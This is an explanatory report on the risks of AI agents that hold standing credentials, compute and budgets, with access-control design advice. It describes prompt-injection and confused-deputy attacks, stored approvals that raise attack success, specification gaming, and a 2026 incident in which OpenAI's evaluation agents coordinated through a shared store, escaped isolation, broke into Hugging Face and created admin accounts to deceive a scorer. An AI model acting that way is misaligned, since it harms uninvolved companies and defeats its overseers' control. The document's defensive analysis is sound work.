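# AI agents that hold their own compute, credentials and budgets: the risks, the limits and the audit

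## What it means for an agent to hold its own resources

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. It can query a database, run a program, send a message or pay a bill. Many agents work inside a person's login while that person watches. Some now keep accounts, access keys, storage, computing capacity and money from one task to the next, and use them without asking for approval each time.

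In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, says never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

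For example, a research group might use an agent to update a dataset it publishes. Every day the agent fetches new records from a paid data source, reconciles them with the existing ones and publishes the new version, which takes about ten minutes. The agent has a cloud account (an account with a company that rents out computers and storage), a storage area that holds the dataset, a key to the paid source, and a budget of $600 a month. If its access stays valid round the clock, the agent needs it only 0.7% of the time.

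### The basic terms

The research group is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The cloud company and the developer of the AI model are not operators, although either can cut the agent off.

A *credential* is a secret or signed token that proves to a service that its holder may act. A password is one, and so is the key to the paid data source. Many services check only the credential and not who presents it, so whoever holds it can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for keys that never leave a piece of hardware, argues that agents today mostly carry secrets that anyone can copy and that give access to far more than the task requires.

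A credential's *scope* is the set of operations and resources it permits. A key that can download records but cannot change the subscription has a narrow scope, while a key to everything in the cloud account has a wide one.

A *grant* is the recorded decision that gives an agent stated access under stated conditions. People make grants, but software enforces scopes, and the enforced scope can differ from the grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a grant that lets an agent send one summary to one named recipient. The system turns this grant into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and delivers the summary to whomever the agent addresses. An auditor who read only the grant would find nothing wrong.

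An agent that holds its "own" resources has access to them, but the group still owns the account and pays the bill. The difference is that the work happens under the agent's name. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. Logs can then distinguish the agent's actions from those of the group's members.

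### What an agent can do with each resource

An account is a lasting relationship with a service, with its own settings, permissions and billing. The agent can use it to read and change whatever its credential covers. If the credential includes administrative rights, the agent can also create more accounts and keys, some of which may keep working after someone cancels the original account.

Storage lets the agent keep files between runs, publish them, overwrite them and delete them. It holds the dataset and any notes the agent leaves for its next run, so an error the agent writes down on Monday can affect its work on Tuesday. Compute is rented processor time and memory. The agent can use it to run programs, including ones it has just written, and to start machines that keep running and costing money long after the daily ten minutes are over.

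Money differs from the other resources because an agent can use it to buy any of them. A budget of $600 a month caps the bill but doesn't settle what the agent may do with the things it buys. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which a task may spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The payment passes every check, since the amount is within the limit, the order matches and the receipt is genuine. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential, which gives the agent access that nobody meant it to have. In another of the paper's cases, the agent signs up for four free machines where the grant allowed one, and this doesn't trigger any spending limit because the agent spent nothing.

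### Degrees of independence

An agent can hold any of these resources under looser or tighter restrictions. In the table, *task-bound access* is issued for one task and ends when the task does, while *standing access* stays valid between tasks and needs no new human decision for each one.

| Arrangement | What a person decides, and when | Who can stop the agent, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | Confirms each action before it happens | The approver, by refusing or simply not answering |
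| Borrowed user session | Starts the agent under his or her own login | The user, by ending the session; an administrator, by disabling the user's account, which locks the user out as well |
| Task-bound access | Approves a task, or a type of task, and its limits | The operator, by cancelling the current credential or issuing no more; otherwise access ends with the task |
| Standing access under the agent's own identity | Approves limits once, for all tasks until further notice | The operator or the service's administrator, by cancelling the credential or disabling the agent's account |
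| A wallet the agent can spend from | Supplies the money and sets the spending rules | Whoever controls the wallet, by freezing it; a funder without that control, only by sending no more money |
| An agent that earns what it spends | Sets the agent up; income then replaces the refills | The operator, if it has kept control of the accounts; otherwise the companies that host the agent or handle its payments, by closing them |

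In the upper half of the table, access normally ends if nobody does anything, because approval isn't given, the session times out, or the credential expires with the task. Standing access continues until someone who knows about it and can revoke it does so. An agent with a wallet is still limited by the money in it, unless the agent has its own income.

One agent can also hold different resources under different arrangements. The dataset agent might receive a new credential for the storage area each morning but keep a standing key to the paid source, because the data company issues no other kind. It therefore makes more sense to use the table to classify each resource than to classify the agent as a whole.

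A higher row does not always mean less access either. The borrowed session can give an agent the widest access of all, even though the agent gets nothing of its own. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes how, at research computing centres, an agent that a user launches under valid credentials inherits that user's authority over files, tools and network connections. The centre verifies who the user is but does not keep checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. If the head of the research group runs the dataset agent from her own login, the agent can reach every file that she can, and the logs will attribute its mistakes to her.

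Requiring human approval is probably the safe choice for rare and serious actions, but it loses its effect when every action requires it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, cites Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through without reading. Cloudflare has an interest in the alternative because it sells the sort of network controls that the proposal relies on, but most computer users will recognize the problem with prompts. An agent that performs hundreds of small operations in ten minutes would produce hundreds of prompts if each one needed approval.

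### What a person has approved

When an agent works "without per-task authorisation", a person has authorised the limits in advance rather than each task. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which hands over part of a person's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. An agent with standing access works under a grant, without day-to-day approvals.

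Someone in the group decided that the dataset agent may write to one storage area, use one data source and spend $600 a month. The agent could then download a particular batch of records on a particular Tuesday without anyone deciding that it should, because the download fell within those limits. Silverlock proposes a similar arrangement for task-bound access. A person approves a template once (this job may read these three tables and post to this channel), and each run receives a short-lived credential under that template. Anything outside the template requires a newly authorised task.

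The operator's approval covers only the limits that somebody wrote down. Suppose a group wants an agent to use only one dataset, but gives it the key to the whole cloud account because that is quicker. The agent's real limits are then those of the key, which nobody decided on.

### Least privilege

The standard advice on where to set limits is much older than AI agents. Under least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 university course slides). For instance, the dataset agent's credential lets it write only to the dataset's storage area. If a faulty run deletes everything within its reach, the group loses one copy of a public dataset and keeps its unpublished work.

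In 1975, the main reason for giving programs only the privileges they needed was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The practice also helps anyone who has to audit an agent, because when someone has misused a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that had it.

According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organisations usually gave human staff permissions by job role rather than by task, because no one could issue an employee new permissions for every piece of work. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when the task is assigned. The paper reports that this is feasible but that obstacles to deployment remain.

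There is a complication in the phrase "necessary to complete the job", because what is necessary depends on how the agent goes about it. The dataset agent could clean new records on its own rented machine, or it could send them to an outside analysis service. If someone looks only at the plan with the outside service, every permission in it seems indispensable, including the one to disclose the records to another company. Zhou and Zhang put the point formally. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should first look for

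π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a good enough plan that needs nothing beyond what it already has. Only if it finds none should it ask for a wider grant, accept a reduced result or seek clarification. This is also a partial answer to the question from Booth and colleagues about unpredictable actions: the operator need not foresee the plan in order to fix the limits that any plan must respect.

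### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much an agent can do, but it does not settle on whose behalf the agent acts. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of this problem, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, the compiler overwrote the file and the billing data was lost.

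The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy observes that its code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the permission for the directory. Attempts to patch the rules for opening a file made them worse, and the last version he wrote down needed fourteen logical operators. He favoured capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name an object and permit its use. With capabilities, a user who wanted output in a file would have had to give the compiler a token for that file, and this user had none for the billing data.

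The same thing can happen to the dataset agent. A supplier of records writes in a comment field that the agent should also copy the group's unreleased files to the public page. The agent can read those files and write to that page, so it complies. The supplier has now published material he could not have opened himself.

Agents are more exposed to this than the compiler was, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text, while the compiler received file names in a place reserved for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

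*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends strict task-bound access as a defence, with human approval where appropriate. This limits what a deceived agent can do, but the agent can still be tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions. The dataset agent must be able to publish, for example, so a planted comment can get it to publish the wrong thing. Zhou and Zhang's distinction between evidence and authority helps here. A document that the agent retrieves may supply facts, such as the address of a recipient whom the grant already allows, but it cannot add a recipient, however it is worded. The check that enforces this has to run outside the model.

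### Why a service account fits an agent poorly

Most organisations already give software access through *service accounts*, which belong to programs, such as a payroll system or a nightly backup, instead of people. If the research group had written a conventional script for its daily update, it would have given the script a service account, and it may be tempted to do the same for the agent.

A script performs only the operations its programmer wrote, so someone can read the code, list those operations and work out which permissions it needs. Any excess permission mostly goes unused unless an intruder takes over the script or a programmer changes it. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, based on text that may include a stranger's comment, so it might use any permission on the account. If the group moves the old account from the script to the agent, the permissions stay the same, but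 the range of likely actions expands to everything they allow.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical service account as having long-lived credentials that developers create, embed in configuration files and never review. The same work argues that an agent is worse than an ordinary service account because it chooses its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw, and because it can pass part of its access to another agent. Silverlock adds that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a table before controls tuned to human behaviour react.

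Some of these faults come from how people run service accounts rather than from the accounts themselves. A service account with a narrow scope, a short-lived credential and a named reviewer would avoid many of them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends something close to this. In its design, the agent gets its own identity, which software renews every few minutes, and a token that names the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, the budget and the expiry date. The agent may delegate only a subset of what it holds. Standards for such identities are still at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one draft specification for agent identity, under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, had only the words "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

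## How lasting access changes what can go wrong

Operators often give agents broad access that never expires so that the work stops less often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) accepts that broad access helps an agent finish its tasks, but points out that an attacker who plants an instruction in something the agent reads can exploit any permissions the task didn't need. Operators who can't foresee which tools an agent will use may also permit all of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that if nobody knows beforehand what a task will need, the system should instead issue access only when a specific action calls for it.

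Access that stays valid between tasks increases risk in six ways, most of which begin with a decision that was reasonable at the time.

### Access outlives its purpose

Access can outlast the work it was granted for, because nobody has to revoke it for the work to finish. If the research group switches to another data source in March, the old key keeps working until somebody remembers to cancel it, and the agent or anyone else with a copy can still use the subscription.

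An agent can keep access longer than it needs it even within a single job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent needs the first file from the start and the second file for only one step. If it can still change the second file after that step, it has what the paper calls lingering authority. The paper's system grants access to the second file when the agent asks for it and removes that access when the step ends.

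Credentials keep working for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, according to Kolhe (2026) in *AI Security*. He takes the number from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. Kolhe builds the AI agent business of Okta, which sells identity management, so the number is best treated as a rough indication.

An old permission does harm when circumstances change and the software doesn't check it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer. In one hypothetical example, an agent that sorts customer support tickets keeps using stored answers after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component. The attacker then reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request.

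The visible sign that access has outlasted its purpose is a credential in use with no current task to explain it. Kolhe imagines an auditor who finds that an agent read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the employee left on day 30. The auditor can notice this only if someone recorded which task the credential was for. A working credential that nobody has used for weeks is an earlier warning.

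### Permissions accumulate

An agent that works for the same group for a year will need an extra permission now and then. Each addition has a reason, while removing an old permission might break something, so the total grows. If Aᵢ stands for the permissions that task i requires and nobody removes any, after n tasks the agent holds

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ,

although the current task needs only Aₙ. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *capability creep* for access that builds up step by step beyond what any single task needs.

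Coding agents ask the user before running a sensitive command and often remember the answer. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly these remembered approvals let other actions run without asking. They worked out how eight products store approvals. For four of them, they then took the actions that would need approval in a fresh installation and measured what share ran without it after a series of harmless tasks. In Goose, which remembers only the name of the approved tool, the share was 100% after one task. In Gemini CLI, which remembers the basic command without its details, it rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode remember much more of each command and ended at 12% and 11%.

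The same study tested whether old approvals help an attacker. It used 508 cases in which a planted instruction tries to make the agent do something harmful, and split the attacker's chance of success into three factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(silent execution | attempt) × P(success | silent execution).

When an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no stored approvals, it attempted the harmful action in 37% of cases, and every attempt led to a new request for approval. After 64 harmless tasks, it attempted the action in 40.8% of cases. Stored approvals let 99.5% of those attempts proceed without a new request, and 68.7% of the attempts that proceeded succeeded, so about 28% of all attacks succeeded. The attempt rate had risen only slightly, so almost all of the difference came from the stored approvals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in 0.2% of cases, and no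 attack on it succeeded, however many approvals were stored.

These figures may overstate the difference in practice, because the calculation assumes that every new prompt stops the attack, and real users sometimes click yes. But the effect also appeared in actual products. In 55 cases run on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, Zhang and colleagues kept the approved action the same and changed the circumstances in which it ran. Stored approvals raised the attacker's success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

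As an agent accumulates permissions, its user sees fewer approval prompts and may well think the agent has learned the job. An administrator can see the problem more directly, because the agent's list of permissions grows while its list of tasks stays the same.

### A stolen credential stays useful longer

The dataset agent works for ten minutes a day, but its standing key is valid for all 1,440. The key is therefore usable for 144 times longer than the task needs:

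(24 × 60) / 10 = 144.

The ratio would be 6 if the group used a new one-hour key each day, and 1 if the key expired when the task ended.

The ratio measures the opportunity for harm, and the harm itself may not grow in proportion. Someone who finds a key in an old log file needs it to be long-lived, since a task-bound key would almost certainly have expired. Expiry is much less of an obstacle to someone who copies the key while the agent is running and can finish the theft quickly. In the Drift theft, described below, copying one company's support records took just over three minutes. The ratio is also a poor guide to the risk from the agent's own mistakes, because the agent makes them during the ten minutes when it needs the key anyway.

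If a thief copies a ten-minute key at a random moment before it expires, it will work for another five minutes on average. A standing key works until somebody notices the theft and cancels it, so how long the thief can use it depends on how closely anyone is watching.

A key used at the wrong time or from the wrong place may have been stolen. If the update runs at six every morning, someone should investigate any use of the key at noon. But a thief who knows the schedule can hide by using the key in the ten minutes around six o'clock. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn against sharing a key among several agents. Sharing gives thieves more places to find the key and leaves fewer hours when misuse would stand out.

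### Harmless permissions combine

An agent can pass every permission check and still do something nobody would have permitted. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *permission laundering* and gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission for each step, but no check covers the three steps together.

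*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten combinations of this kind. An agent that can read files and send data over the network can leak the files. If it can read stored credentials and send data out, it can leak the credentials, which the paper rates as more serious.

As an agent gains permissions, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them, so an operator who raises an agent's permissions from 4 to 12 over a year has 66 pairs to consider instead of 6. Some harmful combinations involve three or more permissions.

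Lasting access also lets an agent spread actions that break a rule only in combination over several days. Suppose the research group's licence forbids it to republish raw records from the paid source. On Monday the agent copies some of these records into its notes to help with a difficult case. On Thursday a later run publishes the notes as documentation for the dataset. Someone who checks only Thursday's run will see only that the agent moved a file it was allowed to read to a page it was allowed to write to.

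Jiang and colleagues propose that every piece of data should carry a list of permitted destinations. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. The raw records in the notes would then have kept their restriction from Monday to Thursday, if the system had stored the lists with the notes. The method works only for data movements that the system can detect, and only if the tool descriptions are accurate.

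Some problems don't show up in any single log entry. To notice such a problem, someone has to follow the data from one entry to the next, and for an agent with standing access this can mean going back over weeks of logs.

### One resource buys another

The dataset agent can use its $600 a month to rent a machine and run programs on it that open accounts with other services. Some of those accounts come with their own storage, keys or free computing time. Each step may be allowed on its own, but the agent ends up with resources that aren't listed in any grant. In Zhu and Wang's example, renting a machine is enough, because the $20 machine comes with an administrator's credential.

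An agent doesn't need money for this. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a catalogue of ways agents harm the people they work for, describes coding assistants that write overly permissive access rules for a company's cloud account and so expose its live databases. The agent gives strangers new access, and someone reviewing only the permissions granted to the agent wouldn't see it.

Cancelling the agent's key doesn't switch off a machine it has rented or close an account it has opened with another company. These resources need their own limits, and the agent needs separate approval to use them.

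The visible signs are machines, user accounts and invoice charges that can't be traced to a grant. Invoices are the easiest to check, but they don't show free resources.

### Storage connects separate runs

Each run of the dataset agent starts with a fresh model session, and its only information about earlier runs is what they left behind. Operators want notes to carry over so that the agent doesn't have to solve the same problems again. However, a mistake in the notes, or an instruction somebody planted there, can then take effect with the later run's permissions.

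*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds the same fault in poisoned memory, gradual privilege growth and leaks between users. In each case, a stored record influences an action although no current permission covers that influence. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey dealt with permissions, so research on what agents remember is well ahead of research on what they should be allowed to do based on those memories.

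The dataset agent might find a note in its storage area with the words "skip the checks for this supplier, already approved". The note could have come from a member of the group, an earlier run that misunderstood something, or the supplier. Unless the storage system records who wrote each file, neither the agent nor an auditor can tell which.

One visible sign is files that no task called for. Another is a change in the agent's behaviour when nobody has changed its instructions, software or model. Both are easy to miss because agents produce many files and their behaviour varies from run to run anyway.

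### Three sources of harm

Suppose the group finds that the dataset's storage area is empty. The agent may have made a mistake. An outsider may have tricked the agent into deleting the files, or stolen its key and deleted them directly. Or the agent may have deleted them because its job was to reduce the number of inconsistent records to zero, and an empty dataset has none. The log could show the same deletion in every case, but each cause needs a different defence.

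Simple limits work well against mistakes, because an agent that errs isn't trying to get past them. *Owner-Harm* mentions coding agents that delete a company's live directories when they have broad file access and an ambiguous instruction to clean up. Narrower access would limit the damage, and a backup that the agent's credential can't access would make it reversible.

An outsider who steers the agent turns it into a confused deputy, and the main defence is again a check outside the model. A more careful model also helps, as the results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest. Neither defence helps against an outsider who steals the key, because the thief doesn't need the agent. The damage then depends on how long the key works, how much it gives access to, and whether it works from any computer.

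The hardest case is an agent that pursues its task by means its operator did not allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. They call this specification gaming. Clearer instructions would help here, but a persistent agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. The operator then needs limits and logs that the agent can't change, and someone who will stop the agent when it starts testing those limits.

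### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025, someone used stolen tokens to enter the systems of many companies that had installed Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The companies used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The tokens for this connection gave Drift standing access to Salesforce.

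The primary report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. It dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, ending the access before it would have expired. Google later found that the thief had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts.

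Larsen and colleagues give no number of victims. The figure of 700 comes from Google's group, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Kolhe goes further than Google did and says that the attackers infiltrated more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* both refer to hundreds of victims, so that description is well supported.

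Cloudflare's report of the theft shows what a thief could do with one token. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on the evening of 12 August, looked around for several days, and copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft and Salesforce notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the revocation and six days after the copying.

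According to Kolhe, the attackers had access to Salesloft's code repository at some point between March and June, and many of the tokens they later used were months old. Cloudflare has since started replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. The attackers had access to Cloudflare's records for about four and a half days, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within that period. Even then, it would have helped only if the attackers couldn't fetch the new secret from the same place as the old one.

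None of this depended on how the chat agent behaved. Drift's operators could have used a perfectly obedient model and lost the same data.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each run was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other runs. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared credential for an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left notes for one another in the store using only this credential, without exploiting any flaw.

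| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One run left a note asking for a missing file; others found such notes and added their own | |
| 26 May | Some runs got around the restrictions on internet access | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the package store | Traced an alert to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary |
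| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and removed the shared credential from new runs |
| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new exchange of notes | |
| 10–13 July | Shared credentials they had found and broke into parts of Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Investigated an alert and began stopping the evaluation |
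| 20–25 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face's break-in and informed the company; removed the agents' accounts, then shut down the model chiefly involved |

The clean-up of 5 and 6 July dealt with a compromised server. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the notes existed or why they mattered. Agents could still leave information in the rebuilt store by other means, and the new exchange began less than three days after the store came online. Some of these agents had also been trained during the weeks when the earlier notes and the internet access were available, and rebuilding the server could not undo any effect this had on them.

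The notes let other runs keep using access that one run had found. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and it posted them where agents in later evaluations could pick them up. On 11 July agents shared a credential for Hugging Face's own production systems, and agents in a separate evaluation later reused it. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found material that earlier runs had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. By then the agents had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI states that its own customers' data was not affected.

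The agents also used their access to gain other resources. In May, agents in a separate research workload used exposed credentials to create a repository and host a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not connected that workload to the July break-in. In July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the events of July for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. It found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating on the evaluation,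 and because they tended to help other agents.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Either way, the agents were pursuing a good score by means OpenAI had not allowed. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and read transcripts the company supplied. They did not set out to confirm the claims in its report.

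The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards and trained the main model to be highly persistent. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that such behaviour was more than a hundred times rarer with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This is the company's own figure, but the July events still don't show how often an ordinary dataset agent would attack anyone. The shared credential and the writable store are much more ordinary, and many operators probably have something similar.

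### A hypothetical procurement agent

In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several of these problems occur together in an ordinary office. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that the work goes smoothly. The organisation reviews the permissions once, when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.

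An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and that seemed low-risk. The attacker gains all of the agent's permissions through it, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs record the payments as a trusted agent's normal work, so the organisation takes longer to notice.

The scenario can't show how often this happens, but each step is plausible. Zhang and colleagues have measured the growth of silent permissions, and the Drift theft reached its victims through a connected tool they trusted. The step with the least evidence is that other agents would come to rely on the procurement agent. If they did, the problem would be harder to fix, because the organisation couldn't switch that agent off without also stopping their work.

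### What task-bound access would prevent

Task-bound access would remove some of these problems and leave others almost as they are.

| Problem | With task-bound access |
|---|---|
| Access outlives its purpose | The credential ends with the task, but an approved template can outlive the project |
| Permissions accumulate | Mostly solved if every task starts with no permissions from earlier tasks |
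| A stolen credential stays useful | Only until the task ends |
| Harmless permissions combine | Still possible within one task, and across tasks if data survives |
| One resource buys another | Still possible; a machine or account that the agent obtained can outlast the task |
| Storage connects separate runs | Still possible wherever the storage outlasts the task |

Zhang and colleagues tested how accumulated approvals affect the success of attacks. When approvals applied to any later use of the same tool, between 11% and 35% of attacks succeeded on the four most vulnerable models. When an approval covered only the exact file or other resource the user had agreed to, the success rate fell to between 1.2% and 3.9%. A system that tied each approval to the current task reduced the rate to zero, but the agent had to ask again whenever a later task needed the same action.

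Approving a template once, as Silverlock suggests, avoids the repeated questions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar design for agents that work periodically. In that design, the owner's long-term authorisation can't be used to act directly, only to create short-lived permissions for each run. A thief who copied one of those permissions would gain little. But the long-term authorisation still needs an end date, or the software will go on issuing new credentials for a project that finished months ago.

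Task-bound access also doesn't prevent mistakes, planted instructions or forbidden shortcuts during the task. OpenAI's runs each had a single task, but they weren't isolated from each other because they all had access to the same store.

It also suits some work better than other work. The dataset agent's day has an obvious beginning and end, and the group could cut its exposure by a factor of 144 without changing what the agent does. A chat agent on a website has to answer visitors at all hours, so its operator would first have to decide what counts as a task. The operator could reasonably treat each conversation as a task and give the agent access only to that customer's records. A thief with such a token could copy that customer's support history in three minutes, but couldn't copy other customers' histories.

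## Deciding whether to grant standing access

An operator can decide whether to grant standing access by asking five questions about each resource. Asking them in order saves work. If task-bound access is enough, for example, nobody needs to estimate how much damage a standing key could do.

| Question | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|
| Would task-bound access do? | If yes: standing access |
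| Can someone undo each effect? | If not: letting the agent cause that effect without prior approval |
| Does something outside the agent limit the largest loss? | If not: standing access, however reliable the model |
| Who else could the agent harm? | If others could suffer a serious loss and haven't agreed to the risk: standing access to whatever could harm them |
| Can a named person stop the agent in time? | If nobody has that job: standing access. If the person would be too slow: relying on that person to prevent the harm |

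The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would first ask whether the job needs an agent. They suggest that organisations also consider simplifying a repetitive process or dropping it.

### How to answer the questions

Convenience alone is a poor reason to choose standing access over task-bound access. There is a stronger case for it when the work has no natural end, as with monitoring, or when a service issues only long-lived keys. Even then, the operator may be able to use a *broker*, a service that keeps the key and performs permitted operations for the agent. The key remains valid after the task ends, but the agent never sees it and can no longer use the broker.

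Some effects of a single task may be easier to undo than others. The group can restore a file from a backup if the dataset agent overwrites it, but if the agent publishes licensed records, strangers may copy them before anyone takes the page down.

A backup can undo an agent's error only if someone notices the error before the backup expires. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily spotted code that visibly failed but often missed defects that passed the available checks, and many were highly confident when they missed them. An operator should therefore count an effect as reversible only if something would reveal the error in time.

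A limit on losses has to work even if the agent misbehaves. A *hard cap* blocks further spending, while an alert only reports it. Neither helps much if the agent can change the billing settings. The cap's period matters too, because a faulty run could use up a $600 monthly cap in one morning, while a $20 daily cap would limit that run to $20. For data, the largest possible loss is everything the credential can read or delete.

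A cap on the operator's bill doesn't protect anyone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. An operator that is willing to risk its own money still can't accept risks on behalf of the people whose records it holds.

Whether a person can stop the agent in time depends on how long it takes to notice the problem, reach that person and revoke the access. The Drift thief needed only about three minutes, and almost any on-call engineer would take longer than that to respond. Ordinary review is much slower, so it can only keep a bad run from being repeated. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub and found a median response time of 13.5 hours in the later half of their reviews.

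### The agencies' case for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The strongest argument for this is that nobody can yet test an agent well enough to know how it will behave. Until tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

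They advise organisations to give an agent narrow access at first, widen it as evaluations support this, and narrow it again after failures. People approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this choice could decide not to ask.

The risk of a task depends partly on the access the agent is given. The dataset agent's job is low-risk if its credential covers one storage area, and much riskier if the credential covers the whole cloud account. An operator therefore can't sort tasks into safe and unsafe ones before deciding what access each would get.

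### Cloudflare's case for broad but brief access

Silverlock starts from the opposite concern, that useful work often crosses several systems. A task "may need broad access", he writes, but only for that task and "ideally not one second longer". In his model, software works out the agent's maximum access when the task starts. This includes only what the approved template, the person or system behind the task, and the agent's own service all permit, and resource owners can restrict it further. Neither the agent nor a person who approves an individual action can raise the maximum during the task.

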